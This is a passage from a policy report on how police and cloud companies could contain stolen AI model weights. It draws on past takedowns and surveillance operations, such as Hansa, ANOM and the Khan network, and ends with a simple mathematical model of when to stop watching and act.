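Stolen weights are of little use without hardware to run them, so O'Brien and colleagues propose that cloud companies shut down stolen or leaked models running on their machines. They compare this to closing servers that host illegal drug websites whose operators are unknown. They want a direct phone line between police and cloud companies for urgent cases, but warn that investigators may need forensic work to trace an incident to the right company. That company's contracts and technology may also limit what it can switch off.

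In 2026, cloud companies are only partly ready to stop customers from running stolen models. Their terms generally let them suspend customers who break the law, so they could close an account that the police had identified. But they don't usually know which model a customer is running, and there appears to be no public standard for recognising a stolen one or for how quickly to act. Fireworks stopped October's second intrusion within a day, but those intruders, unlike paying customers, had no permission to use its machines. The new US rule on renting out restricted chips gives data centres abroad more reason to check who their customers are, though its purpose is to keep the chips from Chinese developers.

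Closing an account doesn't delete the holder's other copies, and a holder with a backup could run the model at another company the same day. The police therefore need several companies to act at once. Otherwise holders will move to whichever company checks its customers least, or break into somebody else's servers.

The biggest limit on denying cloud access is that cloud companies can't switch off machines they don't own. A holder who buys an eight-chip server doesn't need the cloud, and a state service probably has plenty of chips already. But at $40,000 a chip, a server would cost at least $320,000, whereas renting one at $3 per chip per hour would cost about $4,000 for a week. Someone who wanted the model for only a week would have to spend about 80 times as much to buy one, though they could resell it afterwards. Shrinking the model to fit on fewer or cheaper chips would lower the price.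 Denying cloud access should therefore work best against people with little money and against large services, which are hard to run on private hardware.

### Decoy files and damaged reputations

In the early 2000s, companies working for the music industry flooded file-sharing networks with fake songs. Jian Liang and colleagues searched FastTrack, the network used by the program Kazaa, and reported in 2005 that fakes were pervasive among recent popular songs. Their study doesn't show how many people gave up looking for the real songs.

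Fake torrents waste more of a downloader's time when the file is large. If nine of ten torrents that claim to contain a stolen model are fake, someone trying them at random will need 5.5 attempts on average to find the real one. At 11 hours per download, that takes about 60 hours, compared with a few minutes for a song. But a sensible downloader would save time by checking a small part of each file first.

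Modern torrents make decoys easier to avoid. Each torrent has an identifier calculated from the hashes of its pieces, so once somebody finds the real model, they can post its identifier and everyone else can ignore the fakes. Police can't ruin the real torrent by sending false pieces, because torrent software checks each piece and discards any that don't match the expected hash. Decoys might work for a few days after the weights are published, or for longer if the people who find the real file keep quiet about it.

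In a private sale, the same tactic makes buyers distrust sellers. A buyer who would pay $100,000 for the real model, but thinks only one offer in ten is genuine, shouldn't pay more than $10,000 for a file they can't test. The real thief then earns less and may decide the sale isn't worth the risk. Police can add to the distrust by posting fake offers or using a seized account to send customers useless files.

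The NCA tried something similar in 2022 with fake booter sites that let visitors register and then warned them that DDoS attacks are illegal. Vu and colleagues counted 7,001 visits in two months, and activity had mostly ended about a week after the peak. Few people saw the sites, but HackForums users began warning each other that the NCA was setting traps, which was partly the aim.

There is some evidence that distrust drives sellers away. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* tracked 39 drug markets from October 2013 to November 2015. It found 627 fewer sellers after Operation Onymous, but 910 fewer after Evolution closed and its operators vanished with their customers' money. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Evolution was the largest market and many sellers would have left however it closed.

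Distrust can also help established sellers. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found that buyers used fewer sellers after Operation Onymous, probably the ones they trusted most. They suggest that police target these sellers and the markets' rating systems. For stolen weights, this would mean discrediting the few sellers with long records of delivering what they promised, since buyers would already be suspicious of newcomers.

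### Paying for information or surrender

A reward can persuade buyers to become informants. In 2005 Microsoft paid $250,000 to two people who helped identify who wrote the Sasser worm, a program that spread between computers by itself. A similar sum could appeal to someone who had paid $25,000 for a stolen model, especially if prosecutors also offered a lighter sentence.

Rewards for information are most useful in a small private trade, where every buyer knows something about the seller. If each of five buyers has a 20 per cent chance of accepting the reward, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. A seller who knows this may sell to fewer people. Rewards are less useful after open publication, because most holders know nothing that the police couldn't learn from the torrent.

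The police shouldn't pay people just for turning in copies of the weights. A holder could turn in one copy and keep another, and the reward would give people a reason to obtain copies. An offer of leniency should require the holder to explain who supplied the file, who else received it and how they paid, and to let investigators examine every device that held it. The answers could lead investigators to other holders.

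### Publicity and the risk of free release

One objection to public action is that it advertises the leak. Ladegaard argues from earlier research that media attention usually surges after a drug market is closed, and that such attention increases trade, probably by bringing in new buyers and sellers. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found no clear sign of this after Operation Onymous. New sellers joined more slowly than before. Sales eventually grew, but the markets had already been growing before the operation.

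Warning adverts can also deter people. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought Google adverts telling people in Britain who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American targets continued to rise. According to Vu and colleagues, the adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, but their effect disappeared soon after they ended. Many booter customers were young and didn't realise they were breaking the law. Most buyers of stolen frontier weights would know they were breaking it, so a warning is more likely to deter someone thinking of downloading a public copy out of curiosity.

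A more serious danger is that a frightened holder will publish the weights. In September 2016 the developer of Mirai, a program that hijacks devices for DDoS attacks, released its code on HackForums. Collier and colleagues write that the developer apparently feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy. Three weeks later, attackers using Mirai hit the internet company Dyn and caused outages at Twitter, PayPal, Reddit and Netflix. A holder of stolen weights would have the same motive, because having a file is less incriminating when thousands of people have it. Publication could also weaken trade-secret cases against later holders.

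Criminals who are leaving the business can also spread copies. After the 2022 booter seizures, Vu and colleagues found an operator offering a booter's source code for sale. Others may retaliate. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled in the four weeks after police closed Webstresser. Collier and colleagues attribute the increase to revenge against the Dutch police, who led the operation.

These cases are better reasons to act quietly than to do nothing. Dutch police kept HollandOnline's arrest secret for about three months. With a stolen model, police could arrest the seller and seize the computers and online accounts at the same moment. That would prevent a last-minute upload unless the seller had automated one or an accomplice had a copy. Waiting also risks publication, as TeamPCP's one-week deadline showed. Once the weights are public, publicity can do much less harm and may help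 get the file removed.

### Protecting the targets

The authorities can reduce the harm from a stolen model without finding any of its holders. A similar approach applies to booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. APNIC objected that the booter seizures left the machines that amplify the attacks online. Fixing those machines would weaken every booter, including those the police don't know about.

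If the stolen model is good at hacking, one way to limit the harm is to repair the software flaws it can find. The developer still has the original and can run it on widely used programs with the usual blocking turned off, then report the flaws to the programs' maintainers. Suppose this finds 80 per cent of the flaws that the thieves would find, and 70 per cent of users install the repairs in time. The thieves would lose 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent of their opportunities. This assumes that users are equally quick to repair every flaw and that all the flaws are equally useful to a thief.

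Repairs can be slow to reach everyone. Vu and colleagues mention that millions of machines were still infected with the Conficker worm years after a large effort to clean them up. A repair can also reveal the flaw to anyone who compares the old and new versions of the program, so users who delay become easier targets. Maintainers should therefore start with software that updates automatically and, before announcing the flaw, help hospitals, power companies and others that are slow to update.

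The authorities can also warn likely targets. If they are secretly watching a seller, they can describe the attacks to expect and recommend specific precautions, such as disconnecting old equipment from the internet, without mentioning the theft. To make biological weapons harder to build, they could ask companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and orders more strictly.

O'Brien and colleagues list withdrawal among the responses to a dangerous model, but it does little about copies that have already been stolen. According to Tech Policy Press (2024), a developer's ability to use such measures is "minimal or non-existent" once the weights are public. The same is true of copies in private hands. If a model is dangerous mainly because it can hack, withdrawing it would take it away from defenders while the thieves kept their copies.

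Giving defenders better access would often make more sense. A thief who took the weights that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share would have the full hacking ability of those weights, while most defenders would have only the restricted Fable 5. Anthropic could respond by inviting more software maintainers and security teams to use Mythos 5. Some of the new accounts might be misused or hacked, but Anthropic could monitor and close them, which it couldn't do with the stolen copy.

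## Operations that watched a network before acting

Most ways of slowing the spread of a stolen model also warn its holders that the authorities know about it, so investigators may want to watch first. There is no public record of anyone doing this with stolen weights, but governments have watched other illicit networks for 13 days to several years before moving against them. Five of these operations left enough evidence in court cases, official reviews or research to judge the benefits and harms of waiting.

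### The Khan nuclear network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied secret centrifuge designs while working in Amsterdam in the 1970s and took them home, where he ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. Centrifuges are fast-spinning cylinders that concentrate the form of uranium used in bombs, and a weapons programme needs thousands of them. Khan bought parts through a network of European engineers, then used it to sell nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

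As the Los Angeles Times recounts in *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005), the CIA heard in 1989 that Khan was supplying Iran. By April 2000, US and British intelligence knew he was also sending enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. They chose to keep watching, and over the next two years they traced the network's base to Dubai and its new factory to Malaysia. George Tenet, then CIA director, said in a speech reported by The Washington Times (2004) that the agencies had pieced together a picture of the network's scientists, front companies, finances and factories on three continents.

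The deliveries continued in the meantime. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes for the United Nations, later dated them in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2008):

| Date | What Libya received from the network |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 20 assembled centrifuges of an older type and parts for 200 more |
| September 2000 | Two centrifuges of a newer type, after which Libya ordered 5,000 and later 10,000 |
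| September 2000 and February 2001 | About two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the material that centrifuges enrich |
| Late 2001 | A precision machine workshop |
| Late 2001 or early 2002 | Documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon |
| From December 2002 | Large quantities of parts for the newer centrifuges |

Everything in the table after the first row arrived while the agencies were watching. By January 2003 the British thought it too dangerous to let Khan continue. That August they got a tip about a shipment from Malaysia to Libya. In October the US and Italian authorities diverted the ship, the BBC China, to an Italian port and unloaded five crates of centrifuge parts. *AQ Khan Redux?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, ranks this among the most important seizures of its kind.

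Libya had been talking to British and American officials about its weapons since the spring. US officials said the seizure persuaded Muammar Gaddafi to give up the programme, which he did in December. Before he announced the decision, US officials had already confronted Pakistan's president with the Libyan evidence against Khan. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. He was pardoned immediately but put under house arrest, where foreign investigators could not question him. According to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2011), the CIA blocked prosecutions and none of Khan's collaborators spent more than four and a half years in prison.

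Officials and experts disagree about whether waiting was worthwhile. John Wolf, who oversaw non-proliferation at the State Department when the network fell, called it "a textbook case of government doing things right". Robert Einhorn, who held a senior post in the same field until August 2001, told the Los Angeles Times that the US could have stopped the network at any time, but that those who wanted to learn more about it first had prevailed. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment saw no gain from waiting, because Iran had obtained centrifuge technology and possibly a weapon design. But Khan's sales to Iran began in 1987, and US officials seem to have missed many of them because they thought he was mainly importing.

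The main argument for waiting is that an early move would have driven the network further into hiding. There is some evidence for this. When its members realised in the summer of 2002 that somebody was watching them, they began shredding papers and deleting emails. But they kept selling, and the large deliveries to Libya began that December. Pakistan was also unlikely to help without better evidence. When a senior US official raised the North Korean deals in January 1999, the prime minister denied any nuclear trade, and former Pakistani officials later said the warnings had been too vague to act on.

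But the agencies could have seized goods as well as issuing warnings. Libya depended on the network for centrifuge parts, so a seizure in 2001 would probably have prevented some deliveries and delayed its programme, whatever the network did next. It might also have deprived the agencies of an intelligence source and made Khan's other customers harder to find.

The wait did little lasting harm in the case of the centrifuges, because the newer ones arrived without their rotating parts and foreign teams dismantled about 500 tons of equipment in 2004. It is harder to excuse in the case of the weapon documents. Libya received them at least 18 months after the agencies had identified it as a likely customer, and Wolf was unsure whether either government knew about the sale before Libya gave up its programme.

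### Khan's centrifuges and his computer files

Khan's network also had weapon designs on computers. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted files from three members of the Tinner family, engineers who had worked with Khan. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that the files included designs for warheads smaller and more sophisticated than the one in the design Libya had bought. A senior IAEA official doubted that the Tinners had the only copies.

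The CIA had pressed the Tinner family into working for it, most likely in 2003. They are thought to have provided information about the network and handed over centrifuge parts, but they apparently never mentioned the weapon designs. Investigators with informants inside a network can therefore still be unaware of the most dangerous thing in it, especially if it is a file someone can hide on a laptop.

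The Swiss government later destroyed the seized files. The Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* warned that this might harm the prosecution of the Tinners. Destroying the files also had no effect on any copies elsewhere.

Stolen weights are much more like the Tinners' files than like Khan's centrifuges. The agencies could follow a shipload of centrifuge parts by satellite, and seizing it kept those parts from Libya. After files are seized, nobody knows how many copies remain. A 500-gigabyte model is about 500 times larger than the Tinners' files, but it would still be easy to hide.

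Stolen weights leave agencies less time to act than a warhead design does. A warhead design is useless without enriched uranium and the skill to build the weapon, and the IAEA concluded that Libya couldn't have made the components. The agencies therefore still had time to act after Libya received the documents. Someone who receives a working model needs only a suitable server and could be using it the same day.

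### Fast and Furious

Late in 2009, agents of the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) in Phoenix, Arizona, identified a group of people buying guns in local shops for traffickers who supplied Mexican drug cartels. The agents knew who many of the buyers were, and some shops told them about purchases. But the agents wanted to catch the people running the ring, so for more than a year they mostly let the buyers keep buying.

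The buyers obtained more than 2,000 guns, according to The Daily Signal's *New Fast and Furious Report Shows Government Could Make Same Mistake Again*. The Justice Department's Inspector General found in 2012 that ATF seized only about 100 of them while the purchases continued. The agents had no reliable way to follow the rest once the guns left the shops. The Inspector General wrote that the buying "continued unabated" while dangerous criminals remained at large, as quoted in East Idaho News' *‘Fast and Furious’ Probe Clears Holder, Faults ATF and Justice Department*.

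On 16 January 2010 Jaime Avila, one of the suspected buyers, bought three rifles. Eleven months later Brian Terry, a US Border Patrol agent, was shot dead, and investigators recovered two of the rifles at the scene. The Inspector General told Congress that ATF arrested Avila the day after the shooting (Horowitz, 2012). Prosecutors charged 20 people in January 2011, and 14 had pleaded guilty by September 2012.

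Agents in Phoenix said prosecutors had told them they lacked the evidence to seize legally bought guns. Eban (2012), in *The Fast and Furious gun walking scandal*, reports that the Inspector General spread the blame widely. A follow-up report from his office, quoted by The Daily Signal, found that ATF and the Justice Department had the opportunity and the legal power to seize guns. Avila's quick arrest after the murder also suggests a lack of evidence was not the only obstacle.

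The ATF agents gained little for the harm they allowed, because watching someone buy a gun doesn't reveal where it goes afterwards. Police who saw a buyer download stolen weights but couldn't observe the buyer's computer would have the same problem. ATF could at least have limited its losses by stopping further purchases, because a rifle, unlike a file of model weights, can't be copied.

### Hansa

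In 2017 Dutch police secretly ran Hansa, a large drug market on the dark web. According to *Lost in the Dream?* (Van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018), the police had received a tip about the location of Hansa's servers. After a year's investigation, German police arrested the administrators and Dutch police took over the site. At that point the police still did not know who most of the buyers and sellers were.

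The Dutch police switched off Hansa's encryption of private messages, which let them read customers' delivery addresses. In early July the FBI closed AlphaBay, then the largest market, and kept quiet about its role. Many AlphaBay users assumed that the site had failed for some other reason and moved to Hansa, which the police controlled.

The police ran Hansa for 27 days. Europol claimed that they collected 10,000 postal addresses and monitored about 1,000 transactions a day, according to *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018) by IDPC, an international network that campaigns on drug policy. At that rate, they would have monitored roughly 27,000 transactions. DutchNews.nl's *Police takeover of ‘dark web’ marketplace sends shock waves through underworld* (2017) reports that the police intercepted hundreds of deliveries. If this means fewer than 1,000, they stopped less than 4 per cent of the trade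 they observed. But the sellers could probably have sold most of the rest on another market, so keeping Hansa open probably added less harm than the 27,000 transactions might suggest.

When the police closed Hansa on 20 July, they announced that they had been running it. To study how sellers reacted, Van Wegberg and Verburgh looked at 220 who joined Dream Market, the largest surviving market, in July and August. They used a search engine that linked sellers across markets by usernames and PGP keys, the codes sellers use to encrypt messages and prove who they are.

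| Earlier market | Share of the 220 new Dream Market sellers |
|---|---|
| AlphaBay only | 50% |
| Hansa only | 2% |
| Both | 8% |
| No earlier market found | 40% |

AlphaBay's sellers arrived quickly after it closed, much as sellers had after the ordinary takedowns described in the previous section. After Hansa closed, hardly any identifiable Hansa sellers arrived, but the number of sellers with no known history rose. Van Wegberg and Verburgh suspect that many of these were old sellers who had abandoned their names because they feared the police knew them. A few who tried this gave themselves away, for example by registering a new key with an old email address.

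A seller who starts again under a new name loses the reputation that attracts customers, so if this explanation is right, the police did more damage than an ordinary takedown would have. But the evidence is indirect. Some of the unknown sellers may really have been new, and Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay before the operation, so fewer of its sellers would have turned up anyway. The study also covered only about six weeks after the closure.

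The trade did not disappear either. Daily sign-ups to Dream Market's forum rose from about 20 to more than 60. Chua (2021) notes that the EU's drugs agency questioned the operation in a strongly worded report. The clearest gains were therefore the names and addresses, and a reason for sellers to distrust the next market.

### ANOM

For the ANOM operation, the FBI set up its own encrypted phone company. In 2018 the FBI had closed Phantom Secure, a Canadian company that sold encrypted phones to criminals, and found that the customers moved to other services, as Corder, Perry and Spagat report. It then recruited an informant from the business to front the new company. American University explains that the FBI got well-known criminals to promote the phones because buyers had to believe the company was genuine.

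The phones ran a messaging app called ANOM, which secretly sent a copy of each message to a server that police could read. The trial began in Australia in October 2018, and the operation ended in June 2021. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, criminals sold more than 12,000 devices to over 300 criminal groups in more than 100 countries, and agents collected 27 million messages. The FBI didn't know most of the users' names at the start, but the users revealed who they were by discussing their business.

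Crime continued during the operation, and the FBI's own service helped some of the criminals commit it. Most of them would probably have used another encrypted phone otherwise, as they had before. The police could intervene when a message revealed an immediate danger, and the FBI said they had averted more than 100 threats to life. They had to intervene sparingly, because too many well-timed raids would have made users suspicious.

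Criminal Legal News reports that Australian police wanted to move against several dangerous groups in May 2021 and knew this would expose the ANOM operation. The authorities closed it the next month. Lawfare's *Legal Tetris and the FBI's ANOM Program* lists 800 arrests and seizures of more than eight tons of cocaine, 250 firearms and $48 million. US prosecutors charged 17 people with distributing the ANOM phones, and all eight who were extradited pleaded guilty.

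In Australia, police distributed only 921 devices, but AAP's *Bad news for alleged criminals nabbed in AN0M app sting* counts 392 people charged there, or more than four for every ten devices. Two of them, known as CD and TB, argued that the police had intercepted their messages illegally. The police had warrants under laws on surveillance devices and criminal investigations, but not under Australia's separate law on intercepting communications, so the dispute was about whether copying a message as it was sent counted as interception.

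AUSPUBLAW's *AN0M in the High Court* follows the case from there. The trial judge and the appeal court in South Australia both ruled against the two men, but in November 2024 Australia's highest court agreed to hear their appeal. Two weeks later the government introduced a bill to treat the evidence as having always been lawfully obtained. Parliament passed it within days as the *Surveillance Legislation (Confirmation of Application) Act 2024* (Australian Parliament, 2024). The men challenged the Act as an improper interference with the courts, but the judges unanimously upheld it in *CD v The Commonwealth of Australia* (High Court of Australia, 2025).

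By then the men had been in custody for more than four years, since their arrests. Police who want to run a decoy service for a stolen model could face the same problem, because a service that secretly copies customers' prompts to investigators works much like the ANOM app. They would be wise to settle which kind of warrant they need before the first customer arrives, since they can't count on a parliament to pass a law afterwards.

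### Playpen

The FBI's operation against Playpen, a website for sharing images of child abuse, involved files that users could copy. In December 2014 a foreign police force told the FBI where the site's server was, and in February 2015 agents arrested the site's creator, Steven Chase. They could have closed the site at once, but the server's records would not have identified its more than 150,000 members, who reached it through Tor, a network that hides users' internet addresses.

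The FBI moved the site to a government building in Virginia and ran it for 13 days. During that time it sent visitors' computers a program that reported their real IP addresses, and collected more than 8,000 addresses in 120 countries. By May 2017 the FBI reported at least 350 arrests in the United States and 55 American children identified or rescued. A court sentenced Chase to 30 years in prison.

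While the FBI ran the site, members continued to share and download images. Defence lawyers argued that the site had become busier, with weekly visitors rising from about 11,000 to 50,000, and that the operation was so outrageous that courts should throw out the charges. Courts generally refused, and the FBI's defenders could point to children whose abusers might otherwise have stayed hidden. But nobody could retrieve the images that visitors had downloaded, and every further copy harmed the children in them again.

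The method also caused trouble in court. A magistrate in Virginia had approved searches of computers far outside her district before the 2016 change to Rule 41 allowed such warrants. Several appeals courts found the warrant defective but admitted the evidence because the agents had relied on it in good faith. In *United States v. Michaud*, the FBI refused to show the defence how its program broke into the suspect's computer. The judge excluded the evidence, and in 2017 prosecutors dropped the case to keep the method secret. Investigators who use a secret hacking tool to identify a holder of stolen weights may also have to choose between disclosing the tool and dropping the case.

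### What the authorities controlled and could stop

Comparing these operations gives weaker evidence than an experiment would, because agencies choose which operations to publicise and most of the figures for Hansa, ANOM and Playpen come from the agencies that ran them. Even so, three differences explain much of how the cases turned out.

| Case | Did the authorities control the channel? | Could people copy the goods? | Could the authorities stop an imminent harm? |
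|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | No, though they had informants and intercepted communications | Centrifuges no, designs yes | They could seize a ship if they knew its cargo, but could easily miss a file |
| Fast and Furious | No | No | Yes, by seizing guns at the shop, but they rarely did |
| Hansa | Yes, for 27 days | No | Partly, by intercepting parcels |
| ANOM | Yes, from the start | No, since the goods were mostly drugs and guns | Often, if a message revealed the plan in time |
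| Playpen | Yes, for 13 days | Yes | They could close the site, but not recall the files |

What the authorities learned depended most on whether they controlled the channel. At Hansa and on ANOM, they saw nearly every message and could change how the system worked and decide when to shut it down. In the Khan and Fast and Furious cases, they relied on what they happened to observe, and they lost track of some of the most dangerous items.

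Police may have no comparable channel to take over after a weight leak. A torrent has no administrator whose arrest would give them control of it. In a private sale they could take over the seller's account, but buyers who already have the file can pass it on by any route and do not have to return to the seller. Hansa's customers had to come back for more drugs, and ANOM's users had to keep talking to each other, so police who controlled those services could see a large part of their business.

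Criminals who trade in weights have to communicate, so an operation like ANOM might pick up some of their deals. But the FBI needed time to win criminals' trust in ANOM, so a similar service would have to be running before the theft. A state intelligence agency that stole the weights for its own use would be very unlikely to choose a phone because a criminal recommended it.

The FBI ran the whole Playpen site and could identify many of its visitors, but it couldn't limit what they did with the files once they had copied them. Many of the images had probably already circulated elsewhere, so keeping the site up for another 13 days had less effect on the number of copies. If only five people have a stolen model, one more sale could matter much more.

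The third difference is that police may get no warning of harm from a stolen model. ANOM's users described their plans in messages that police could read, so officers could sometimes warn a target or make an arrest. A holder who runs a stolen model on a private server doesn't need to tell anyone what it is for, so police could know the holder's name and address and still learn of an attack only when the victim reported it.

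The nearest equivalent to Hansa would be a service whose seller keeps the weights and charges people to use the model. If the police took over that service, they could read the prompts, as with a decoy, and also block dangerous requests. They would learn about the paying customers, but not necessarily about the person who stole the weights or anyone else who already had a copy.

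## When to keep watching and when to act

Even police who have taken over a seller's service won't know everyone who has the weights. At some point they have to decide whether to keep watching or to act on the names they have.

### Two losses that nobody can undo

The best argument for monitoring is that police can end a watch with an arrest whenever they like, but can't go back to watching afterwards. Suppose ten people have the weights and the police know about one. Arresting that person removes one holder and may warn the other nine, who can then encrypt their files, abandon their aliases and move the model to another machine. If the police keep watching instead, that person's next message or payment may lead them to a second holder. Khan's associates started shredding papers when they realised somebody was watching them, and a holder of weights could hide the evidence much faster.

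An arrest doesn't always warn everybody, though. If buyers know only their seller, police may be able to arrest one buyer without the others hearing about it, at least for a few weeks.

The best argument for disruption is that a holder can make another copy at any time, and nobody can recall that copy. Watching can feel more successful than it is, because the list of known holders keeps growing even when the number of unknown holders is growing too.

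The police risk a permanent loss whether they act early or wait. Acting early may end their chance of finding the other holders, while waiting may let the weights spread beyond their reach. The choice depends largely on whether the police find holders faster than existing holders pass the weights to new ones.

### Whether it is already too late

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the US government has few options once weights have spread, because nobody can "unrelease" them. They think most of the government's preparation should go into preventing theft. Their proposals include locking down the data centre that holds the weights, disrupting the attackers' operations in advance and, for the most dangerous systems, moving the research into a secure national laboratory.

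Wasil and colleagues base this on a scenario in which a foreign state steals a model that can do AI research by itself, probably with an insider's help, and uses it to build more powerful systems. In that case they are probably right, because police can't arrest a foreign government. They suggest that the response might require international coordination with everyone who has the weights.

If a criminal has sold copies to five buyers, the police might find all five, and stopping a sixth sale would still be worth something. "Few options" is too pessimistic for a small private trade in its first weeks, though it is a fair description of a state theft or a public torrent.

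Preventing a theft is better than responding to one, because even a good response avoids only part of the harm. But planning a response costs little compared with securing a data centre against a foreign state, so the government can afford to do both.

### A simple model of the best time to act

A small calculation can show how the speed of copying affects the decision. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these rates for stolen weights. It makes five assumptions:

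- The police have identified no holders at the start, and the number of holders grows at a rate g per week.
- The police identify unknown holders at a rate k per week.
- Every holder does the same amount of harm each week.
- When the police act, they remove every holder they have identified.
- The remaining holders do harm for another D weeks but make no more copies.

Take the number of holders at the start as 1. After t weeks there are e^(gt). New holders begin unidentified, whoever supplied them, so the number of unidentified holders, U, changes at the rate

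U′ = g·e^(gt) − kU.

The first term is the new holders and the second is those the police have just identified. Starting from U = 1, the solution is

U(t) = [g·e^(gt) + k·e^(−kt)] / (g + k).

If the police act after T weeks, the total harm is what all holders do before then, plus D weeks of harm from those still unidentified:

H(T) = (e^(gT) − 1)/g + D·U(T).

The effect of waiting slightly longer is the derivative:

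H′(T) = e^(gT) + D·[g²·e^(gT) − k²·e^(−kT)] / (g + k).

At the start, when T = 0, this equals 1 − D(k − g). Waiting reduces the total harm only if this is negative, so watching pays only if

D(k − g) > 1.

Watching for a week allows each holder to do another week of harm. But it also reduces the number of unidentified holders by a fraction of roughly k − g, and each one fewer prevents D weeks of harm.

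To find the best time to act, set H′(T) to zero. Multiplying by g + k and rearranging gives

e^((g + k)T) = Dk² / (g + k + Dg²),

and taking logarithms gives

T = ln[Dk² / (g + k + Dg²)] / (g + k).

Suppose D is 17 weeks, which could be what remains of the open-weight lag. Let k be 0.3, so that the police identify about 26 per cent of the unknown holders each week, and let g be 0.1, so that the number of holders doubles about every seven weeks. Then D(k − g) is 3.4, and the best time to act is after about 2.5 weeks. Starting with ten holders, the averages are:

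| Weeks of watching | Holders | Identified | Unidentified | Total harm (holder-weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 170 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 152 |
| 2.5 | 12.8 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 143 |
| 4 | 14.9 | 8.9 | 6.0 | 151 |
| 6 | 18.2 | 12.4 | 5.8 | 181 |
| 8 | 22.3 | 16.0 | 6.2 | 229 |

A holder-week is one holder having the model for one week. Acting at once removes no holders, because the police haven't identified any yet, but by assumption it stops the copying. Doing nothing for the same 17 weeks would allow about 447 holder-weeks, so even acting at once prevents more than half of the harm. Watching for 2.5 weeks first prevents another 27 holder-weeks. If the police watch for more than about 5.4 weeks, the result is worse than if they had acted on the first day.

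Between weeks 6 and 8, the police identify between three and four more holders, but the number still unidentified rises. That number is lowest after 2·ln(k/g)/(g + k), or about 5.5 weeks, and the best time to act is never later than this, however large D is. When D is small, it is better to act early. If D were less than five weeks, watching wouldn't be worthwhile, because there would be too little future harm to prevent.

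Now suppose g is 0.25, so that the number of holders doubles in less than three weeks. D(k − g) falls to 0.85, and the police should act at once. If they watched for 2.5 weeks anyway, the harm would rise from 170 to about 223 holder-weeks.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The assumption that copying stops when the police act favours acting early, but takedowns of drug markets and booters reduced activity for only a few weeks. If the remaining holders kept multiplying at the old rate g, each would account for (e^(gD) − 1)/g holder-weeks after the action, instead of D. With g at 0.25, this is about 276, and the best policy changes from acting at once to watching for about four days first. With g at 0.1, the best time to act moves from 2.5 weeks to 3.9 weeks. The real effect of police action on copying is probably somewhere between a complete stop and no change.

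The calculation also assumes that the remaining holders have D more weeks no matter when the police act. But if D comes from the open-weight lag, each week of watching shortens it. With a fixed end date 17 weeks from the start, watching is worthwhile whenever k is greater than g, and the best time to act is after about 3.2 weeks for the slower spread and four days for the faster one. If the condition D(k − g) > 1 only just fails, the police should therefore act within days.

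Incomplete removal weakens the case for watching. Some identified holders will have a backup or live where the police can't reach them. If the action removes only a share s of them, the condition for watching becomes D(sk − g) > 1. In the example, removing half gives 0.85, so watching isn't worthwhile unless the police can remove at least 53 per cent of the holders they identify. They should therefore find out early whether they could arrest the people on their list.

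In the extreme case, a state holds a copy that police can't remove, so that copy should have little influence on when they arrest the other holders. If the state is the only holder and doesn't share the weights, g is close to zero and intelligence agencies can watch for a long time without the number of copies growing. The government should still start repairing software and protecting likely targets immediately, because the state could use the model at any time.

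The best time to act is the same when the concern is a single catastrophic use, because the chance of one depends on the number of holder-weeks. If each holder has a one in 1,000 chance per week of causing a catastrophe, acting at once would leave a chance of about 15.6 per cent that somebody does so, and acting after 2.5 weeks would leave 13.3 per cent.

The decision changes if some holders are much more dangerous than others. If nine holders each pose a risk of one in 1,000 and the tenth poses a risk of one in 50, the tenth accounts for about 69 per cent of the total risk. The police should normally arrest that person as soon as they can, even if the arrest warns the other nine.

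The risk of public release is a stronger reason to hurry. In the slower example, the first week of watching saves about 24 holder-weeks at the starting rate. If a release would add 1,000 holders for 17 weeks, or 17,000 holder-weeks, an extra release risk of about one in 700 per week would cancel that benefit. If each person who downloaded the public copy did only a hundredth as much harm as a private buyer, the police could tolerate an extra risk of about 14 per cent per week. Acting can also provoke a release, as fear of arrest apparently did with Mirai, so the relevant risk is how much more likely a release becomes if the police wait instead of acting.

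The police won't know k or g accurately. They could estimate g from the dates of sales and k from how quickly they turn unknown holders into known ones, but both estimates would depend on a rough guess at how many holders they had missed. Suppose they think g is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.25. Compared with acting at once, watching for 2.5 weeks prevents 27 holder-weeks of harm if g is 0.1 but adds 53 if it is 0.25, so it is worse on average. Watching for one week is better than either, with an average harm of about 166 holder-weeks, and it gives the police time to learn which value of g is closer.

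These results depend on invented numbers, but they suggest that a reasonable watch on a spreading file lasts days or a few weeks. The operations against Khan and the Arizona gun buyers lasted more than a year. A watch of that length would make sense for stolen weights only if hardly anyone was making new copies.

### Watching most holders and stopping some

The police can watch most holders of the stolen weights, stop anyone who is about to attack, and act against the whole group later.

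If the police could stop every identified holder from doing harm without alarming the rest, the best time to act in the slower example would move from 2.5 weeks to about 3.8, and the total harm would fall from 143 to 131 holder-weeks. This assumes that identified holders could still pass on copies. The condition for starting a watch would stay the same, because the police have not identified any holders on the first day.

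If the police could also stop identified holders from passing on copies, again without alarming anyone, they could keep watching as long as D(k − g) was greater than 1. They will rarely have that much control, but taking over the main seller's account is so useful because it gives them some of it. They can then stall new buyers while they look for the old ones.

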